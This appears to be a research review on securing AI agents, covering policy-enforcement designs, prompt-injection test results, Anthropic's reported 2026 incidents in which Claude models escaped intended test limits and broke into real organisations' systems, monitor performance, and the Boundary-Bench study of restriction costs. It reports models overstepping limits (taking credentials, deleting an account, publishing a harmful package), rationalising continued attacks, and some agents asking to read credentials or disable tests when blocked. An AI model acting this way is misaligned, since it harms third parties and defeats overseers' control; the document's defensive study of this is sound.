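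Some scenarios had many more trials than others. When the researchers gave each scenario equal weight, OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), a fairer estimate than the 57 points in the table. Leaving out 116 trials affected by a fault in the simulated services changes the estimate only slightly, to 40.5. On 20 tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with written rules alone and in 2 of 227 with OBPE.

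Completed tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that OBPE was supposed to deny or hold for approval, and these counted as incomplete when it did. Agents completed 71.7% of the tasks where OBPE was supposed to let a request through with something removed. They completed 90.0% of the tasks where it had no reason to interfere, but there were only five of these, too few to show how often OBPE would get in the way of ordinary work. The researchers designed both the tasks and the policies, and their company has its own version of OBPE in production.

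An agent can sometimes guess a value that has been removed from a reply. In 4 of 1,065 trials with the full version of OBPE, the agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, it inferred hidden details from the number of records that matched its searches. Similarly, if the web server's agent receives an order with the name removed but the street address intact, it may be able to identify the customer from the address.

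### Someone has to write the policies

All three designs need policies, and CaMeL's designers list "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them" among its drawbacks. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and admits that he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud.

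AgentDojo's four simulated settings require 28 policies for tools that change something, plus rules for labelling the output of 46 tools that only read, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. A large company may have hundreds of services, and Tallam and Miller expect the policies for them to become inconsistent and full of duplicates. Policies also have to change with the task, as Christodorescu and colleagues illustrated with the project tracker.

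Progent has a model write the policies and asks a person only about expansions of the agent's permissions. This removes most of the writing, but the person still has to judge whether a new permission is reasonable, and Claude Code's users approve almost every request. OBPE has whoever is responsible for the data write one limit for all agents. That person is more likely to know which fields are sensitive and doesn't have to predict every task. A company that labels its customer table once gets some protection against every agent it later installs.

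In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026), Ji, Wu and colleagues reduce the work in another way. They use mandatory access control, in which a central authority sets rules that individual users and programs can't override. Their framework labels whole tools, agents and databases in advance and tracks how information moves between them. A policy can then block a path from a private database to an outside message without anyone labelling the individual records. No attack succeeded in their tests, which included AgentDojo and attacks passed from one agent to another, and the framework completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, they assume that an agent exceeds its task only when outside text prompts it to, which leaves out overeager actions.

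Policies also need tools to describe the data they return. OBPE can remove the address from an order only if it can identify which part of the reply is the address. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 (13%) declared the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody also has to write that description and keep it up to date.

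### Commands and clicks

A policy can refer to the recipient and text of a "send email" tool call, but a shell command has no such separate parts. One command can read a file, change it and send it away. An interpreter that can't follow what happens inside the command would have to assume that the output depends on every file the command could have opened, so on the web server it would treat even a list of page names as a customer record.

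Policies are hard to apply to clicks, because the same click can log a user in or delete her data, depending on what is under the pointer. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead applies policies to the requests that a browser sends to websites. The shop receives a request to buy something whatever combination of clicks led to the purchase, and a policy can refer to that request. The websites' developers have to supply information about what their requests mean. Desktop programs often have no comparable layer where a policy could apply.

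*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents. These agents normally look at the screen before every click, which CaMeL doesn't allow its planner to do. The planner instead writes a program with branches for the situations it expects, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A separate vision model looks at the screen, finds buttons and describes what is there, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

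The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 31 (28%) of the 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The lower figure is closer to what a user would experience, because she may not know which attempt worked, and a failed one may already have changed her files. Success depended mainly on the planner, so the much stronger models available now would probably do better. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

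The result answers only half of the objection. Text on the screen can't add a step to the plan, but the researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. So this version wouldn't stop a plan from copying a customer record into an email. A misleading page can also make the vision model report something false and send the agent into the wrong branch of the plan. The researchers tried two extra checks against this, and attacks got past both.

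The web server's agent doesn't need a screen, and it may not need a general shell either. It regularly edits pages, restarts services and reads logs, and the company could give it one tool for each of these jobs, with a policy and labels short enough to fit on one sheet of paper. If a task requires shell commands, the company can run them under an account that can't open the customer records. The interpreter could then label the output by what that account can read, and the agent could send the owner a list of page names.

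## Security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

In 2026, several Claude models reached the open internet during security tests and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic and one of its contractors had assumed that a network limit was in place without checking it. The tests took place before release, without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products, so they don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. They do show what can happen when people assume that a limit exists. An administrator who gives an agent an account without access to the customer records should likewise check that the account can't open them.

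### What the models reached

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into machines on a test network and find a hidden piece of information. The security company Irregular built the test environments. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the models could search. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

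Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have gone online. In six of them, which it grouped into three incidents, the model entered a real organisation's systems.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run, it also deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
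- An internal research model broke into a company's systems after its own target had shut down.

Anthropic had begun its review because of an OpenAI incident in July. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw in internally hosted software to leave a test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The Claude models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic was not Irregular's only customer affected, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar accident in Irregular's environment in August.

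In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its earlier search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, and found no other case as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how likely an agent is to misuse an open connection, because many of the other runs presumably ended before the model came across the internet. In three of the four incidents, the models went looking elsewhere after they had failed to solve the exercise or lost contact with the target. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept it from stopping. When Anthropic replayed the research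 model's run with a working way to give up, it always quit within four turns of losing its target.

### Months without an alarm

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at that point had not noticed the intrusions either. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months, while the one from January went undetected for about seven. The public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package responded fastest. Its automatic security system removed the package within an hour, although nobody there knew about the test.

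Monitoring worked better at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access for a test that began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, whose model was one of those involved, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Detection took three days rather than three months, but the Claude runs lasted only 10 to 34 hours, so an alarm that slow would have come after the damage.

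### How the models reacted to signs that the targets were real

In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model was the only one of the three that had stopped by itself. The company warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to conclude that more advanced models respond better. By September, it had replayed parts of the runs many times, sometimes changing what the model saw.

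| Model | What it wrote about its target | What it did | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise. | Continued | Signs that access was forbidden mostly stopped it. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated. | Continued | Only an unambiguous statement stopped it. |
| Internal research model | The targets were simulated, until it recognised a real company. | Stopped | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. |

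The last figure justifies Anthropic's caution, because the one good outcome may have been luck. If the model had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half the runs would stop within about 120 actions. If instead a model that has once decided to continue tends to keep making the same decision, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

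Anthropic considers Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying of the three models, even though Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7. This weakens the evidence that newer models behave better.

### Why a false statement about the environment did harm

A model that has been told it has no internet access can explain any system it reaches as part of the exercise. Realistic details don't rule this out, because designers of security exercises add them on purpose.

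Suppose a model trusts the statement enough to put the chance of a real connection at 1%, then finds something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance should rise only to about 9%, so a careful reasoner could dismiss one such sign. After three independent signs of that strength, it should be about 91%.

Mythos 5 had far more than three. When Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning about 1% of the time. The false statement may have started the error, but it can't explain why the model persisted in it for so long.

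Anthropic initially gave the statement more weight. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

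The replays support the revision. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time. Adding evidence of a real connection raised this to about 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

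Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company's site in 69% of replays, and in 67% when a record showed that the company had existed for years. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the site said that access was not permitted, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. It fell to zero when the user's turn included a firmer note. The original prompt had contained no such limit.

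Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions. If someone misconfigures the firewall, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and leaves the model with no rule for its actual situation. The administrator of a web server should likewise tell an agent not to move files off the server, rather than that it can't.

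The instruction is still only a backup. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was at the end of its prompt, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. In a run with more than a thousand actions, an instruction at the top of the prompt can be much further back than that.

### Checking that the boundary exists

Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have revealed the problem sooner. To check for a route, a program on the test network can try to connect to an outside address before each run, and the run doesn't start if the attempt succeeds. Boundary-Bench, for example, probes its environments before a run. Such a probe adds only seconds to a run of ten hours or more.

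The program has to try every route to the internet, including those from machines that the agent doesn't control at the start. Opus 4.7's own container had a direct connection, so a probe from there would have found it. The research model got online through other machines in the exercise, so a probe run only from where the agent started could have passed and missed that route.

Some software avoids the inconvenience of a failed start by running without its protections. Claude Code does this by default when its sandbox can't start. The user can then make the same kind of mistake, assuming the sandbox is on when it isn't. For a test that asks a model to attack things, refusing to start is the better default.

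Probes would probably miss an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's incident, and they can't show that a necessary connection is safe, such as the approved address through which files left Claude Cowork. A boundary can also change during a run. Live monitoring covers some of these cases, and it should be easier here than on the web server, where an alarm has to distinguish a leak from the traffic of thousands of visitors. A sealed test needs only a connection to the model, so any other outgoing connection is reason to end the run, with no need for a threshold or a judgement about the agent's intent.

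The administrator can sign in to the web server under the agent's account and try to reach a harmless address that is not on the allowlist. The firewall should block the connection. The administrator should repeat the test after every change to the firewall, and from every other machine the agent can use.

### Which monitors would have caught the runs

Anthropic ran several of its existing monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents, using the most aggressive of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

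| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers on released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Review of transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged | Flagged, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the cyber classifiers react to the exercise's instructions, which call for an attack. They would have ended a properly sealed test just as quickly, which is why testers switch them off. Auto mode did badly on the research model's run, possibly because the run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

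The reviewing model flagged so little of the Mythos 5 run because it could read the agent's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50% of the actions. This is good evidence for hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, as Claude Code's harness does. But in the research model's case, the agent's own words revealed the harm, which is evidence for letting the reviewer see them. A company could run the review both with and without the reasoning, at roughly double the cost.

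### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its internal tests now run with a classifier that checks for attempts to leave the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation.

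The weakness also appeared outside Irregular. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to similar rules. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and testers have to verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Every prompt has to state the permitted targets and actions, and a monitor has to watch the run live. Testers must also confirm that the exercise can be solved, since several of the models began to look elsewhere when it could not be.

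Newer models behave better, but the network limit is still necessary. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation is designed to provoke such actions, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce. The newer models took these actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

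Most of what is known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on language models to grade its replays. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least examine that case. It also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement ran for eight weeks from about early September and could be extended.

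METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation by early December. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, but relied on the report alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the OpenAI incident. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments.

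## Boundary-Bench and what restrictions cost

A working network limit would not have hindered Anthropic's security tests, because the exercises did not need the internet. Most agents do need some of what a strict policy takes away, and without it they may fail at their tasks or spend more money to finish them. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Permission Denied* using Boundary-Bench, software that adds security restrictions to an existing set of test tasks.

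### Three policies

The researchers, who work at the company Accomplish AI, tested 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling programs, training small models and setting up servers. Each agent was a model in a particular harness, such as Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

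| Policy | Administrator rights | Network | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Unrestricted | All files |
| No administrator rights | No | Unrestricted | Whatever an ordinary user can change |
| Strictest | No, with further limits on privileged operations | 205 approved domains | Its workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders |

Linux enforced the restrictions. The agents were not told about them and learned of a restriction only when a command failed with an ordinary error. Before each run, probes confirmed that every restriction worked.

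The study measured how much the restrictions interfere with the agent's work, not how well they protect anything. Even the strictest policy limits only what the agent can change, so it would not stop the agent on the web server from reading the customer records. The administrator would have to add a limit on reading them, which should interfere little because the agent's usual tasks don't involve the records.

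### What the agents lost

The first measure is the change in success rate, in percentage points. Grok 4.5 passed 82.0% of its runs under the open policy and 74.9% under the strictest, a loss of 7.1 points. The second is the change in cost, as a percentage of what the same agent cost under the open policy. One pass through the 89 tasks with Grok cost $46.20 under the open policy and $123.49 under the strictest, so the change is

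100 × (123.49 − 46.20) / 46.20 = 167.3%.

| Agent | Success, open | No administrator rights | Strictest | Cost of 89 tasks, open | Cost, strictest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 | +29.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 | $36.62 | +46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 | +16.0% |
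| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 | +21.4% |

Under the strictest policy, all 12 agents succeeded less often and cost more. Grok's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most (the median increase was about 32%). Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, with a fairly small increase in cost. Sonnet still cost more per passed run under that policy, $2.82 compared with $1.85 for Grok, because it was much more expensive to begin with.

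Most of the drop in success came when the agents lost administrator rights. The average success rate of the 12 agents fell from 73.7% to 61.4% at that step, and then to 59.4% when the researchers added the other limits. Network and file limits could still have a larger effect on their own, because some of the actions they would block may already have failed at the first step. Installing a program in a system folder, for example, fails without administrator rights and would also fail with a read-only file system. The second step also changed the network, files and privileges together, so the study can't separate their effects.

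With only three runs per task, small differences are unreliable. Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol each did about 2 points better under the strictest policy than under the milder one, which is probably noise. The difference between Sonnet's loss of 18.3 points and Luna's loss of 18.0 is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between Sonnet's loss and Grok's is probably real.

That gap also depends on the harness. When Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok in Codex, it lost 13.9 points, almost twice as much as in its own harness. A company would have to test the combination of model and harness it plans to use.

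### Tasks that the policy made impossible

A strict policy makes some tasks impossible, so some failures under it are not the agent's fault. The researchers checked for this by replaying each task's reference solution. Under the strictest policy, 50 of the 89 solutions worked unchanged. For another 32 tasks, the researchers wrote new solutions that stayed within the limits.

The policy ruled out the remaining seven. Six require changes to protected folders. One of these involves setting up request logging on nginx, a common web server, with settings and logs in system folders. The seventh requires a file from a website not on the allowlist.

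Without these seven tasks, the drop in success rate ranges from 2.4 points for Grok to 13.5 for Sonnet. Grok spent $1.28 on the seven under the open policy and $47.85 under the strictest, calculated by subtracting the cost of the 82 solvable tasks from the total. About 60% of its extra cost therefore went to tasks it could not complete. Sonnet's spending on the same seven rose only from $9.63 to $13.18.

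Five of the grading programs also wrongly required a detail that the policy blocked and the task did not call for, such as finding a tool through the administrator's settings when the agent had built it in its workspace. The researchers widened these checks without removing any, which raised the success rate on one task from 0% to 80.6% and on another from 0% to 19.4%. The rates on the other three tasks did not change. The table uses the original graders, so it overstates the average loss by about one point.

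One grader had the opposite fault, passing 13 runs of the task that needed the blocked file because the agent submitted the exact expected number, without any sign that it had done the calculation. The models may have memorised the answer. An agent that cannot reach its data may still return a plausible result, and a check of the result alone will not reveal that the data was missing.

Checking whether the reference solutions still worked under the policy was a good way to predict its effect on success rates and costs. On the 50 tasks where they still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance, and the average cost was 1.14 times as high. On the 32 that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost was 2.59 times as high. A company could test a planned policy the same way, by replaying a few completed jobs under it before paying for any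 agent runs.

### Setting up a git web server

One of the 32 tasks resembles work on the shop's web server. The agent has to set up a server that receives files through git and publishes them on a web page. The 12 agents succeeded in 21 of 36 runs under the open policy (58.3%) and in 7 of 36 under the strictest (19.4%).

The grader for this task was one of the five with a faulty check, but fixing it did not turn any failed run into a pass, so the faulty check does not explain the drop. The reference solution installs system packages, creates a user account and starts a login service as administrator, all of which the policy blocks. The researchers found a permitted solution by rebuilding the necessary parts inside the workspace, which is much harder than the original task.

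An agent that maintains an existing server has an easier task, because the software and accounts are already in place and it only needs to edit pages and restart a service. The researchers also applied one general policy to all 89 tasks and deliberately made no exceptions, while an administrator can write a policy for one server. The 19.4% figure is therefore a reason for caution about setting up a server under general restrictions, but it is probably far too pessimistic for routine maintenance under restrictions that fit the job.

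### Retries, detours and lost time

Davidovich and colleagues found at least one refused action in 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest policy, or about a third.

| Limit | Runs with a refusal | Refusals | Average per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privileges | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

The network count is high because of retries. About 62% of the refused connections went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Some of these retries were automatic, since software installers often retry failed downloads, and the records don't distinguish automatic retries from the agent's own. Agents did not repeat actions after file and privilege errors, whose messages look final, whereas a network refusal can look like a temporary fault.

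Many agents tried another permitted approach. The researchers read 200 restricted runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and found that almost all of the extra cost came from detours, such as building a tool from its source code or using substitute data. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate stayed at about 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

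A workaround can also produce work that nobody else can use. In a statistics task, every agent installed the required software in its own folder, and nearly all the runs produced correct estimates. But all 36 runs failed because a newly opened session couldn't find the software.

The next table shows how runs ended on the 82 solvable tasks.

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
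|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong result | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the added failures were timeouts, and agents hardly ever stopped early. A failed run counts as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth for its task, so an agent that worked for half an hour and then honestly reported that it was blocked is counted as having produced a wrong result. The table therefore can't show how often agents reported being blocked.

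### Telling agents about their limits

A company would probably tell its agents what they may do, so restrictions may hinder agents less in deployment than they did in Boundary-Bench. The researchers did not test agents that had this information, but work on other systems suggests how it might change the results.

Cursor had a similar problem when it introduced its sandbox. Its agents kept retrying blocked commands, according to Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. The company changed the harness so that a failed command's result showed which restriction had blocked it and sometimes recommended asking for more access. Agents then recovered better, and scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved, though the company gives no figures.

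In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks, with a check that refused forbidden tool calls. In one version, the agent was told only that the call had not run; in the other, it was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint. The explanations reduced refused calls from 983 to 719, and the number of refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. The success rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations seem better at preventing wasted attempts than at helping agents complete tasks, at least for models of this size.

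An agent facing an impossible task needs permission to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into programming tasks, for example by making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could fix the fault, eight models had enough evidence to recognise this after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls, and 34.0% of runs used up the 80-step budget or hit another harness limit.

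The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. With the tool, only 6.7% of runs reached a limit. The share of runs in which an agent asked for something unsafe after it had enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. These unsafe requests included reading protected credentials and disabling tests. An easy way to stop therefore also makes agents less likely to try to break the other restrictions.

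The tool had drawbacks. In ten runs, agents handed over a task because of a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had tried again. About a quarter of the handover notes lacked something the recipient needed, usually an account of what the agent had already done. One model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, used the tool in only a fifth of the runs that called for it.

In Boundary-Bench, such a tool would probably have saved the most on the seven impossible tasks, which accounted for so much of Grok's costs. It might have been harmful on the 32 tasks where a permitted solution existed but was hard to find, because an agent might have handed them over too soon.

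NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent can ignore what it is told about its limits, so the limits themselves have to stay in place. On the web server, the administrator could tell the agent which folder it may edit and whom to ask for anything else.

### Why organisations loosen limits

In Boundary-Bench, restrictions add little to the model cost of each task. Grok's cost per task rose from 52 cents to $1.39, and Sonnet's from $1.28 to $1.55. Failed tasks cost more if a person has to finish them. Suppose each takes an employee half an hour at $60 an hour. Sonnet fails about 16 more of the 89 tasks under the strictest policy, which adds about $490 in staff time to $24 in model costs. Grok fails about 6 more, which adds about $190 to $77. On these assumptions, the restrictions cost less with Grok, even though its model cost rose by 167%.

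Employees notice these failures every week, but they rarely notice a leak that a restriction prevented, so the administrator hears mostly from people who want the restrictions removed. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security* (2026) reports a survey in which 90% of organisations pressed their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI. The exact figure deserves little weight because Delinea, which ran the survey, sells identity security and benefits from such a result.

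A smaller survey in *SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a sandbox for Macs, suggests that inconvenience matters too. Of 68 respondents who used coding agents, 35 had never used an isolated environment for them. Of the 33 who had, 7 complained that sharing files with the sandbox was difficult or slow, and 4 complained that the sandbox slowed down their work or their computer.

Some restrictions offset part of their overhead by reducing interruptions. Sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% at Anthropic, and Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. Boundary-Bench doesn't measure this benefit because its agents ran without anyone approving their actions. The overhead also depends on the method. CaMeL, for example, nearly tripled the number of tokens a task used.

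Blocking an action can even help an agent succeed, if the action was a mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change can corrupt the records a task depends on, so the task fails even though every tool call appears to work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that on airline and retail tasks, agents with enforced rules succeeded more often in cases where the rules had blocked something. Boundary-Bench, by contrast, mostly blocked steps that the agents had good reason to take.

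Giving the agent administrator rights would be the most dangerous way to loosen its limits, because an agent with full control of the machine could also remove the file and network limits enforced there. An organisation may still be tempted to do it, since removing those rights accounted for most of the lost success. The seven impossible tasks suggest narrower exceptions, such as one writable folder or one more approved address.
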